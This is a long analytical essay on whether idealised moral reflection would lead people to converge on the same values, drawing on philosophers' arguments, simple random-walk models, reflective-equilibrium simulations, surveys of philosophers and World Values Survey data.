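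Sobel shows that this doesn't work for every preference. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also wanted not to be cruel, but he wanted this even if he came to want to be cruel. Preferences of this second kind are ideals. For Smith's full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are ideals and hold the same ideals. Even some personal preferences are ideals. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look, and they needn't think that people who disagree are making a mistake.

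The distinction between tastes and ideals matters for the long-term future because differing tastes are easier to accommodate. One person can live in the mountains and another by the sea without either thinking that the other's home makes the world worse. But someone who thinks it is wrong to leave a galaxy empty when it could contain a trillion happy lives won't drop that ideal on learning that somebody else prefers empty galaxies.

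Agreement can also be too vague to help. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life. Sobel calls such agreement thin, and contrasts it with the thick agreement of two people who both want to hear the same Rolling Stones album very loud. Two groups planning how to use a galaxy would need fairly thick agreement.

Hubin asks which part of Smith's procedure could make the desires of very different people converge. Learning facts can change desires more than many philosophers assume. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake might lose the desire after learning how much it frightens his family. But he would lose it because he also cares about his family. Suppose one person wants others to flourish and another wants them to suffer and die, each for its own sake. Hubin sees no reason to think that true beliefs and coherent desires would ever lead these two people to want the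 same things.

Hubin raises two further problems for Smith. The first, the divergence hypothesis, is that reflection could drive some conceivable agents further apart. Two citizens could begin with slightly different preferences about income tax and, after correcting their mistakes, end up with one wanting a radically equal society and the other wanting a free market with hardly any government. The second, the underdetermination thesis, is that one person could reach either of two endpoints from the same starting point without making a mistake. Several sets of general desires can fit the particular desires a person starts with, just as several theories can fit the same observations.

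Requiring desires to be coherent doesn't obviously give ideal reflection a single endpoint. Hubin illustrates this with someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Wanting all three berries and neither citrus fruit would be tidier, but it is hard to see what error that change would correct.

Smith's view requires unanimity, so a single exception would refute it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that he never adequately answered Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal, who might reason perfectly well and still not want to stop. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects an earlier step, the claim that what people have reason to do is what they would want if fully rational. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concludes that his book gave the wrong account of what makes intrinsic desires (desires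 for things for their own sake) open to reasoned criticism. He hasn't given up on the idea that they are open to it, and now looks for a better account in the nature of agency.

These objections damage Cotton-Barratt's argument less than Smith's. Hubin stresses that humans might agree because of a lucky fact about human nature. That wouldn't help Smith, whose claim covers every conceivable rational agent, but it might be enough for step 4 of Cotton-Barratt's argument if humans decide the future. However, Hubin says he is also very pessimistic that actual humans would agree, and his underdetermination thesis could apply to them just as easily.

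Smith's other claim, that nobody has reasons without convergence, implies that if thoughtful people would end up with different desires, nobody would have a reason to prefer a wonderful future to a terrible one. Sobel finds it hard to take seriously that his reason to avoid pain depends on what every other rational agent would want, and he seems to be right. If endpoints differ, futures can still be better or worse by the standards of each endpoint, and the problem becomes whose standards will shape the future.

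### Parfit's claim about beliefs

Derek Parfit made a related claim in *On What Matters* (2011), but about beliefs instead of desires. He thought people would have similar beliefs about reasons and morality if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This claim was important to Parfit's moral realism, because if people disagreed deeply even under these conditions, it would be hard to trust anyone's ability to recognise moral truths.

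Parfit argued that much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, self-interest and other causes that ideal conditions would remove. He also argued that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles. The three are Kant's ethics, contractualism (on which the right principles are those nobody could reasonably reject) and rule consequentialism (on which the right rules are those with the best results). In a passage from 1984 that Sobel quotes, he added that belief in God had long held back free moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, so nobody could yet predict whether it would reach agreement as mathematics does. Smith said he substantially agreed. Sobel points out that this weakens Smith's own argument from history, because much past agreement relied on religious authority.

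Parfit needs a way to identify distorting influences without first deciding which conclusions are right. This is easy for a slave owner's profits, which we can tell distort his thinking about slavery just by knowing that he would be poorer without slaves. Sympathy for suffering animals is harder to judge. It might help a person see a moral truth or distract her from one, and people who disagree about animals will classify it differently. If everyone who dissents counts as distorted, the claim that undistorted people would agree is trivially true.

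Parfit could answer that people can set aside the easy cases and see how much disagreement is left. This is fair, but the agreement he found among the three theories is mainly about which acts are wrong. People could agree that lying and cruelty are usually wrong and still disagree about what to build in other galaxies. They could also share all of Parfit's moral beliefs without wanting to act on them, so his claim supports Cotton-Barratt less than Smith's claim would if Smith's were true.

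### Coherent eccentrics

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was obviously irrational. Sharon Street disagreed in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, which also discusses Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer.

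Street's argument has two premises. The first is that characters like the coherent Caligula need not have any false beliefs or inconsistent desires, and the second is that no values exist independently of what valuing beings care about. If both are true, nothing could show the coherent Caligula to be mistaken about what he has reason to do. The first premise alone threatens convergence, because if it is true, learning facts and removing inconsistencies won't change what he values.

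Parfit replies that what agony feels like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. On this view, the Tuesday man has missed a truth, so he doesn't have all the facts. This reply depends on moral realism, which Street denies in her second premise. Even if Parfit is right, Caligula might accept that he has such a reason and keep torturing people.

One can also reply that no known person has been perfectly coherent, as Street's Caligula is. Historical tyrants had confused and conflicting desires like everyone else, and some of those desires might have led them to stop if they had thought clearly. Street's characters are good evidence against convergence among all conceivable minds, but very weak evidence about the people likely to shape the future.

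*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* gives an example much closer to views people actually hold. Negative utilitarians think reducing suffering matters most, and a consistent one might conclude that life should not exist anywhere in the universe. Someone else might conclude that the universe should be full of flourishing life, because its joys outweigh its sorrows. Both seem able to hold coherent views while agreeing on how much joy and suffering there would be. If both would keep their views after ideal reflection, there are at least two endpoints, and each person would consider the other's best future one of the worst.

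### Choosing how to reflect

So far, this report has used "ideal reflection" to mean roughly one thing. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks who decides what counts as ideal. Forethought cites the essay for a sustained version of the argument. Carlsmith challenges idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. He had more or less accepted this view himself.

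The view looks easy to apply to someone like Fred, who picks the wrong box only because he doesn't know where the diamond is. But most people's desires are tangled, and sorting them out takes more than correcting a mistaken belief.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This version can't explain why, and thinks the patterns probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the other version calls this a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. He still has to decide whether that process led to an insight or to values alien to his own.

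Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who reads everything will read this novel too. Afterward, she will say it opened her eyes, though her present self would call it brainwashing. Someone has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure.

- People could look for a procedure that is best whatever anyone thinks of it. Full information is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't determine how to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions, or in what order to have experiences that change one's desires.
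- They could use whichever procedure they currently prefer. They may be torn between several, though, and their present preference could itself be a mistake.
- They could use the procedure they would prefer after reflecting ideally. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Many procedures would also approve of themselves, including one that brainwashed a person into wanting paperclips.

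The argument doesn't prove that endpoints differ. Carlsmith allows that many procedures might lead to much the same place, in which case the choice between them wouldn't matter much. He also suggests tolerating some vagueness. None of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend everything on eating bricks, so he can be sure that would be a mistake even if those selves disagree about much else.

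The second reply lets people reject terrible futures without settling every detail of how to reflect. It helps less with choosing the best future, because on a fussy view two of those selves could both reject bricks, torture and boredom, yet each regard the other's favourite future as nearly worthless. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing which of these possible selves to trust. If he is right, there may be no fact about where a person's ideal reflection ends until they make that choice.

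### If there are moral truths

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely it is that most people with power will reach the right moral view and act on it, if nothing such as extinction or an early, permanent mistake prevents it. They call this WAM-convergence, for widespread, accurate and motivational. If this were likely, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a great future, because he would work out what is good and then want it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

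WAM-convergence requires people to be motivated by the good *de dicto*, which means that they are trying to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice works hard to help the poor. If she would change course after learning that something else was better, she is motivated by the good *de dicto*. If she would carry on in the same way, she wants to help the poor rather than to do what is best, and philosophers say that she is motivated by the good *de re*. People with only this second kind of motivation would find it hard to hit a narrow target, because they wouldn't change course on learning that they were missing it.

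Moorhouse and MacAskill then present a dilemma. The first possibility is that moral realism is true. People can then discover the same truths, so their beliefs are more likely to agree. But there is no obvious reason for truths that don't depend on human attitudes to match what humans like, and the correct view may strike most people as weird or even alien.

Whether people would act on the moral truth depends partly on how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person at least some motivation to avoid it. On this view, people who learned the truth would be motivated to act on it, at least somewhat, so they might choose not to learn it. Forethought compares this to people's reluctance to be lectured about giving to charity. Externalists think that a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care. On their view, everyone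 could learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

The internalist half is weaker, because people can avoid an unwelcome truth only if they have some idea of what it is. Those who avoid the charity lecture already know its conclusion, but a person who has no idea what the correct view of population ethics requires has little reason to avoid studying it. People with a lot to lose might still avoid moral reflection in general. Moorhouse and MacAskill also grant, in a note, that on strong forms of realism, reflection might give people a new desire to do good.

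The premise about alien truths is also open to question. Realists usually treat firm moral intuitions as evidence, so a realist who trusts the intuition that agony is bad shouldn't expect the truth about agony to be alien. But few people have firm intuitions about a trillion artificial minds or the use of distant galaxies. The truth could agree with common sense about everyday life and still seem very strange on the questions that affect most of the value.

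Other obstacles to motivation have little to do with realism. Very capable AI advisers could help people reflect. But politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people might instruct AI advisers in the same way. Someone buying her partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, she would rather spend the money on strangers, but she would probably still buy the present. And an argument that would persuade people after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

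### If there are none

For the case where moral realism is false, Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on what someone prefers. In its simplest form, an outcome is better if and only if the speaker now prefers it. People prefer different things. For example, each person especially wants to avoid their own starvation. So society can't converge on everyone's present preferences.

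A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what people would prefer after ideal reflection. If one kind of reflection were objectively correct, this could produce agreement. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that any normative standard is objectively correct, and making an exception for methods of reflection would be odd. If each person instead reflects in the way they favour, their conclusions will depend on free parameters, meaning questions that consistency and factual knowledge leave open.

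In Moorhouse and MacAskill's best example, two people, call them Ada and Ben, both reflect for a long time and become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain. They agree on all the facts, including how much energy each possible brain would use and what goes on inside it, but they still have to decide which experiences contain the most pleasure.

Ada might rank calm, unbroken bliss as the best experience, while Ben prefers the thrill of discovery. There could also be a vast range of other experiences that no human has had. If anti-realism is true, no property of an experience shows everyone how valuable it is, so Ada and Ben can't settle their disagreement by examining the experiences more closely. Even familiar pleasures seem to have little in common. Parfit listed satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy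 and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality they share.

As a made-up example, suppose Ada and Ben are both classical utilitarians, but each thinks that the other's favourite experience yields a tenth as much pleasure per unit of energy as their own. If Ben controls all the resources, Ada thinks the future achieves 10% of what it could. If they divide the resources equally, each thinks it achieves 55%. With ten such utilitarians, each with a different favourite and a tenth of the resources, each thinks it achieves only 19%.

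One could reply that the best experience is the one a mind is most strongly drawn to, which would give Ada and Ben a fact to look for. Forethought answers that many people value experiences that don't attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone, or that normally repel them, such as hard exercise or a sad film. This shows that not everyone uses the proposed test now, but two committed hedonists might still accept it after reflection. They would have to settle on the same test, though, without any independent fact that makes it the right one.

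Ada and Ben's disagreement also matters less if many experiences are nearly as good as the best. If each thought the other's favourite was 90% as good as their own, either could decide the whole future and the other would lose little. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few experiences to be far better than the rest, but there is little direct evidence for this. The example therefore strongly supports the claim that Ada and Ben would disagree, but gives weaker support to the claim that their disagreement would lead to a disastrous loss.

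Some readers suggested another way out, which is that after reflection people might care about others getting what they want. If Ada gave equal weight to her own ranking and to Ben's satisfaction, a future that Ben considered perfect would be worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 to her, just enough to count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such preferences would help but doubt that people should count on them, because so much reflection may have made Ada and Ben very different from the people who once felt close to each other. They compare the hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever.

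Most people aren't classical utilitarians, so they have even more to settle. They need a theory of what makes a life go well, a list of any other things that matter, and a way to weigh these against each other. If any good matters less the more of it there is, they also need an exact formula for how its value declines. The method of reflection raises further questions, such as how much weight to give first intuitions, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far a person is willing to move from their starting point. If there were ten independent questions like these and two people had a 90% chance of giving the same answer to each, they would agree on all ten only about 35% of the time.

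That last figure assumes that the answers are independent, and they probably aren't. Two people who both give great weight to simple theories may answer several other questions the same way as a result. Even so, it is hard to see why human nature would fix all the answers precisely. People evolved a shared dislike of pain, but there was no selection pressure for a shared view on which of a billion unfamiliar kinds of bliss is the most efficient.

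### A partly random walk

People now agree about many moral questions, but Forethought warns against inferring that they would agree more if they reflected more. If two people start from the same place and each walk 10 metres in any direction, they will still be close together, but that gives little reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so they may agree now only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge.

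Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible views. In a note, they model this as Brownian motion, the random movement of a speck of dust in water. Two views start at the same point in a plane and move independently. The expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection makes it ten times as large. It is always √2 times the expected distance of either view from the start. Walkers who set off in straight lines in different directions separate much faster, because the gap between them grows in proportion to the distance walked.

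In a Brownian motion model, nothing pulls people towards an endpoint, but whether such a pull exists is what the two sides disagree about. Adding a pull to the model shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that views lie along a single line and that two people start at the same place. In each round of reflection, each person takes an independent random step with a typical size of 1. In the version with a pull, each person first moves a fixed percentage of the way towards a common endpoint. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) gap between them.

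| Rounds of reflection | No pull | 1% pull per round | 10% pull per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 14 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 3.2 |

A 1% common pull makes no noticeable difference after four rounds, but after 10,000 rounds the gap between people is fourteen times larger without the pull than with it. This supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's main use of the picture, since early closeness is poor evidence about what happens later. It also means that the picture can't show that people will drift far apart, because someone who believes in even a weak common pull should expect the gap to stop growing.

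The gap also stops growing if people gradually change their minds less, perhaps because they run out of new arguments. If each random step is 10% smaller than the last and there is no pull, the typical gap levels off at about 3.2, just as it does with a 10% pull. The two people end up at different but fairly close endpoints. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the steps to get larger instead, because future technology may let some people drastically alter their own minds, while others stay much as they are or rely on differently trained AI advisers.

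A pull towards an endpoint doesn't guarantee enough agreement either. In the model, random steps of constant size always leave some distance between people, and on a fussy view even a small distance may lose most of the value. If two people are pulled towards different endpoints, as Hubin's two taxpayers might be, reflection will separate them more reliably than chance would.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest two reasons why reflection might lead different minds to the same view. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other, or good experiences might convince whoever has them that those experiences are good. Either would affect aliens and AI systems as well as humans. They therefore think reflection is more likely to lead a wide range of minds to agree, or hardly any, than to lead only humans to agree. Cotton-Barratt also considers agreement among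 humans alone the least likely outcome, though for a different reason.

This conclusion follows if the target is very narrow, because shared human preferences are then too imprecise to guide everyone to it. If the target is wider, humans could agree closely enough for their purposes while aliens did not. In the model, shared human nature might pull people to within ten units of each other. Whether that counts as convergence depends on how much value is lost over ten units.

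### From under 1% to 5–10%

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that WAM-convergence is unlikely, but they don't think the future is close to hopeless. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%. After analysing them in more depth, he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

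The figure is an average over possible futures that avoid extinction and similar catastrophes. It could mean a 7% chance of a near-perfect future and otherwise almost nothing, or a certainty of getting 7% of the possible value. The first fits Cotton-Barratt's sketch much better, since he expects most futures to be either great or worth far less. If none of these futures is worse than extinction, an average of 10% allows at most a 20% chance of a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the possible value, because a larger chance would by itself push the average above 10%. An average of 5% allows at most a 10% chance. If some futures are much worse than extinction, the chance of a mostly-great one could be higher.

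The estimate is best treated as MacAskill's considered judgement, because the essay doesn't calculate it from separate probabilities. It partly reflects the hope that a minority who reach the right view can trade with everyone else.

To see how agreement alone could contribute, suppose someone gives realism a 50% chance. If realism is true, there is a 60% chance that most people with power will find the right view, and a 30% chance that they will act on it if they do. If realism is false, there is a 1% chance that they will converge on the view this person would reach. The chance of WAM-convergence is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 9.5%. Nearly all of it comes from the realist case, so the most useful evidence for revising the figure would be about whether anything pulls different minds towards the same moral view, and whether people act on such a view when they find it.

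## What the evidence shows about moral convergence

Nobody has observed ideal reflection, so all the evidence on whether it would lead people to the same moral views is indirect. Philosophers can program simple agents that reflect without mistakes and count how often they end up agreeing, but the agents have no experiences and their beliefs aren't about anything. Researchers can question professional philosophers, who have reflected more than most people, though only for decades and mostly with each other. Surveys of whole countries show whether values converge as people get richer and have more contact with each other, but these changes aren't the same as thinking harder. Organisers can also bring political opponents together for a few days to see whether discussion moves their views closer, but the discussions are usually about policy rather than what is ultimately good.

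Disagreement in these settings is weak evidence against convergence under ideal conditions, because every setting lacks something important. Agreement is also weak evidence for it, because people can agree for reasons unrelated to good thinking. The results are most useful where one explanation predicts them much better than another.

### Simulated reflection

Reflective equilibrium, named by Rawls, is the best-known account of careful moral thinking. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and adjusts both until they fit together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, it is an open question which judgements a person may start with, and a permissive answer is to allow any opinion they hold. Since the 1970s, critics have complained that people who start with different opinions will end up with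 more coherent versions of the same opinions.

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned this account into a formal model. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) used the model to test the critics' complaint. In the model, an agent can accept, reject or leave open each sentence in a small stock. The sentences it accepts or rejects are its commitments. Its theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same stock, and a fixed list of valid arguments determines what follows from the theory.

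The agent wants a theory that accounts for its commitments, that implies a lot with few sentences (systematicity), and that lets it stay close to the commitments it started with (faithfulness). With the weights Freivogel mainly used, a combination of commitments and theory scores

Z = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The agent picks the theory that scores best given its current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

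For example, an agent might start with three judgements. A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. And a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five. The agent then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle supports the judgements about the judge and the bridge but forbids diverting the trolley. With the weights above, the agent adopts the principle and gives up its judgement about diverting the trolley. It could instead have resolved the conflict by finding a different principle, which would have led to a different equilibrium.

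Freivogel's main test used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each about seven sentences with no content. He gave each set two random starting positions, for a total of 26,000 runs. He counted only full equilibria, in which no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and the theory implies exactly the agent's commitments. About half the runs (13,621) reached at least one.

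In 77% of those successful runs, the agent could reach only one full equilibrium. In the others, ties between equally good adjustments could lead the same agent to different endpoints without any mistake, as one would expect from Hubin's underdetermination thesis. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each agent had exactly one possible endpoint, 648 (27%) had the same endpoint for both agents.

In a second test, Freivogel tried every possible starting position for 30 sets of arguments. Seven sentences with three options each give 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 positions, leaving out the one with no commitments. For a typical set, 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore ruled out most positions, yet in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can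 justify several views but not just any view.

Agents can also move closer together without reaching the same endpoint. Freivogel calls two positions compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. But this rise overstates how far the agents moved towards each other. An agent whose starting position is inconsistent counts as incompatible with everyone, so it can become compatible with others just by making its own views consistent.

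His measure of similarity is more informative. The distance between two positions is 2 points for each sentence on which they contradict each other, plus 1 point for each sentence on which only one of them takes a view. With seven sentences, the maximum distance is 14. Similarity is 1 minus the distance divided by 14, and on average it rose from 0.46 to 0.57. The average distance therefore fell from about 7.6 points to about 6.0, a drop smaller than the 2 points that a single contradiction adds.

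Freivogel also ran the simulations with other weights.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with the same single endpoint | Compatible pairs, start to end | Average similarity, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% to 57% | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% to 31% | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% to 31% | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% to 30% | 0.56 to 0.57 |
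| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% to 23% | 0.54 to 0.55 |

Agents agreed most when they gave a lot of weight to systematicity and least when they gave a lot of weight to their first judgements. Freivogel thinks the demand for systematic theories produces the agreement, because few simple theories imply a lot.

But both agents in a pair always use the same weights and the same list of arguments, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill think people will settle some free parameters differently, including how much weight to give first intuitions. Two agents with different weights would presumably agree less often. Freivogel himself expects real cases to produce more endpoints. A detailed philosophical application of the method can involve more than a hundred sentences, which allows over 3¹⁰⁰ positions and many more ties.

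Adding more people makes agreement harder too. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which every member of a community is sure to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how its members deliberated.

A moral realist can fairly reply that these agents had nothing to discover. Freivogel's sentences have no meaning, so no starting position is closer to the truth than another, whereas real people may start with intuitions about pain or cruelty that already point toward the truth. In the simulations, coherence without experience or moral insight seems able to reduce hundreds of positions to a couple of dozen. That is far too little convergence for someone with a fussy view, who would regard most of those endpoints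 as a disaster.

### What philosophers believe

Many professional philosophers have spent a career testing their moral intuitions against arguments. In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take a survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023).

One question was about the three main families of ethical theory. Virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties and limits on how people may treat each other, and consequentialism from outcomes. Respondents could choose more than one, and 37% chose virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. Two people drawn at random from those who chose exactly one of the three would agree 34% of the time, compared with 33% if the three were evenly split.

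In the same survey, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. So most of these philosophers think there are moral truths, but they are almost evenly divided about which kind of theory describes those truths.

Parfit would say that the labels exaggerate the disagreement, because the best versions of some rival theories support the same principles. But philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well, and the answer affects what a great future would contain. About 45% favoured an objective list, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Another 16% favoured getting what one wants, and 11% favoured pleasure or good experiences. Many of the rest gave another answer or didn't know the debate well enough to answer.

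Bourget and Chalmers had asked 30 of the same questions in 2009, so they could look for changes. They compared similar departments across the two surveys and looked at the people who answered both times.

| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 | 2020 | Same people, 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
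| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Other, several or no answer | 32.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% | 30.6% | 27.6% |

Philosophers moved slightly towards agreeing that there are moral truths, but not on which theory of them is correct. "Other" answers increased partly because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several theories at once. Without the "other" answers, the chance that two philosophers from similar departments would choose the same theory was 34% in both years.

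Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, most views shifted by less than two percentage points after Bourget and Chalmers adjusted for changes in how many people chose any of the listed answers. The largest shift was on a moral question, and it was away from the majority view. In 2009, 75% of these people said one ought to divert the trolley, and 6% said one ought not to. By 2020, the figures were 67% and 11%.

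Eleven years is a short time, and the survey probably makes philosophers look more divided than they are, because most of its questions are live controversies. It has no question about whether slavery is permissible, since almost everyone would have given the same answer. Philosophers also have professional reasons to disagree, because someone who thinks the standard view is right has less to publish.

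They do agree about some contested matters. About 77% wouldn't enter a machine that could give them any experiences they liked, 78% thought abortion permissible, and 72% thought capital punishment impermissible. Better reasoning could explain this, but so could their similar educations and often similar politics. Half preferred socialism, while 28% preferred capitalism.

People also choose what to study. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% of those who took a side accepted theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The arguments for God may be better than outsiders realise, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say they can't determine the direction of causation from their data. The same uncertainty affects Cotton-Barratt's observation that he tends to move towards the views of people who have thought longest about a topic. He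 may be learning from their reflection, or adopting the views that made them want to reflect on it.

### Expertise and the order of questions

If philosophical training makes moral judgements more reliable, it should protect them from influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

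Each participant judged two cases in random order. In one, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person. In the other, someone saves five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path or dropping a person through a trapdoor. Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, for instance a disease about to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants instead read the same options described by how many people would die. People tend to prefer the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

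Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half their participants wait at least 15 seconds before responding to each case. They encouraged these participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case.

The order and wording of the cases substantially affected judgments, and philosophers were no less affected than the others. The delay didn't reduce these effects, and neither did familiarity with the cases, a stable opinion about them, or expertise on the issues in question. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later work has confirmed these findings.

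Bourget and Chalmers's PhilPapers survey provides an independent check on the effect of question order. It asked philosophers about both the trolley and the bridge. Among those who said not to push the man, 33% of those who answered the bridge question first also said not to divert the trolley, compared with about 16% of those who answered it second. Question order may therefore have changed how roughly one in six of these philosophers answered perhaps the most familiar puzzle in their field.

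Such effects could change the conclusions people reach through reflection. In earlier experiments, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found some evidence that order also influenced which principles people accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. A philosopher might accept the doctrine and spend years building on it, while a colleague who saw the same cases in a different order rejects it. However, the evidence was tentative. Order affected philosophers' views of some principles and not others, and the pattern was reversed for people outside philosophy.

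Strong order effects seem to be uncommon, however. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions in both directions, and none of the eighteen comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Ideal reflection would also presumably remove the effect, since someone who learned that order had swayed her would want to correct for it. The experiments are better evidence about the reflection that real societies will do than about ideal reflection. They suggest that training and a little extra thought don't reliably remove irrelevant influences, though 15 seconds is a very weak test of what a lifetime of thought could do.

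### Forty years of national values

Michael Smith based his argument for convergence on history, in which he thought moral arguments tend to bring people into agreement. We can check part of the recent record against the World Values Survey, which has asked representative samples in many countries about their values since 1981. By 2022, 76 countries had taken part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents, and the survey had asked 40 questions about values in every round.

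On 27 of those 40 questions, the countries' average answers tended to spread further apart over time. The trend was modest on a typical question and large on a few about tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% for euthanasia and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

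This seems to count against a well-known theory of how values change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to care less about obeying the group and more about autonomy and self-expression. Christian Welzel calls autonomy and self-expression emancipative values, and thinks wealth and security encourage them. If they are right, countries should come to share these values as they get richer.

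But a growing gap between countries doesn't rule out eventual convergence. Suppose that acceptance of divorce follows the same path everywhere, rising from 10% to 20%, 50%, 80% and finally 90% at intervals of twenty years. One country starts immediately, and another stays at 10% for forty years first. The gap between them grows to 60 points over the first sixty years and disappears over the next sixty, so researchers who surveyed only the first forty years would see only divergence.

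Some of the data fit this story. The spread on the most divisive questions has levelled off in recent rounds. Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes in both 2000 and 2020, and both incomes roughly doubled over that period. On a scale from 0 to 1, the view that homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, but both places moved in the same direction. Their answers to another question converged. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

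Other data don't fit the theory. On obedience, Pakistan moved away from Australia rather than following it along the same path. On the questions where countries diverged most, support for emancipative values has stayed roughly flat in Africa and Asia for four decades, though many Asian countries have become much richer. In Europe, richer countries have values further from the world's midpoint, which fits the theory if they are ahead of everyone else. But in Asia and Africa, there is no clear link between wealth and distance from that midpoint, although these comparisons use fewer countries.

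Countries with similar incomes still tend to have similar values, so Inglehart and Welzel are right that wealth matters. But neighbouring countries have also become more alike, with the link between proximity and similar values roughly doubling in strength over the seven rounds. Countries with similar religions also resemble each other, even after accounting for wealth and location.

Values can also move apart within a rich country. American election surveys show more polarisation over political issues in 2024 than in 1988, mainly because groups of like-minded citizens moved further apart between 2008 and 2020.

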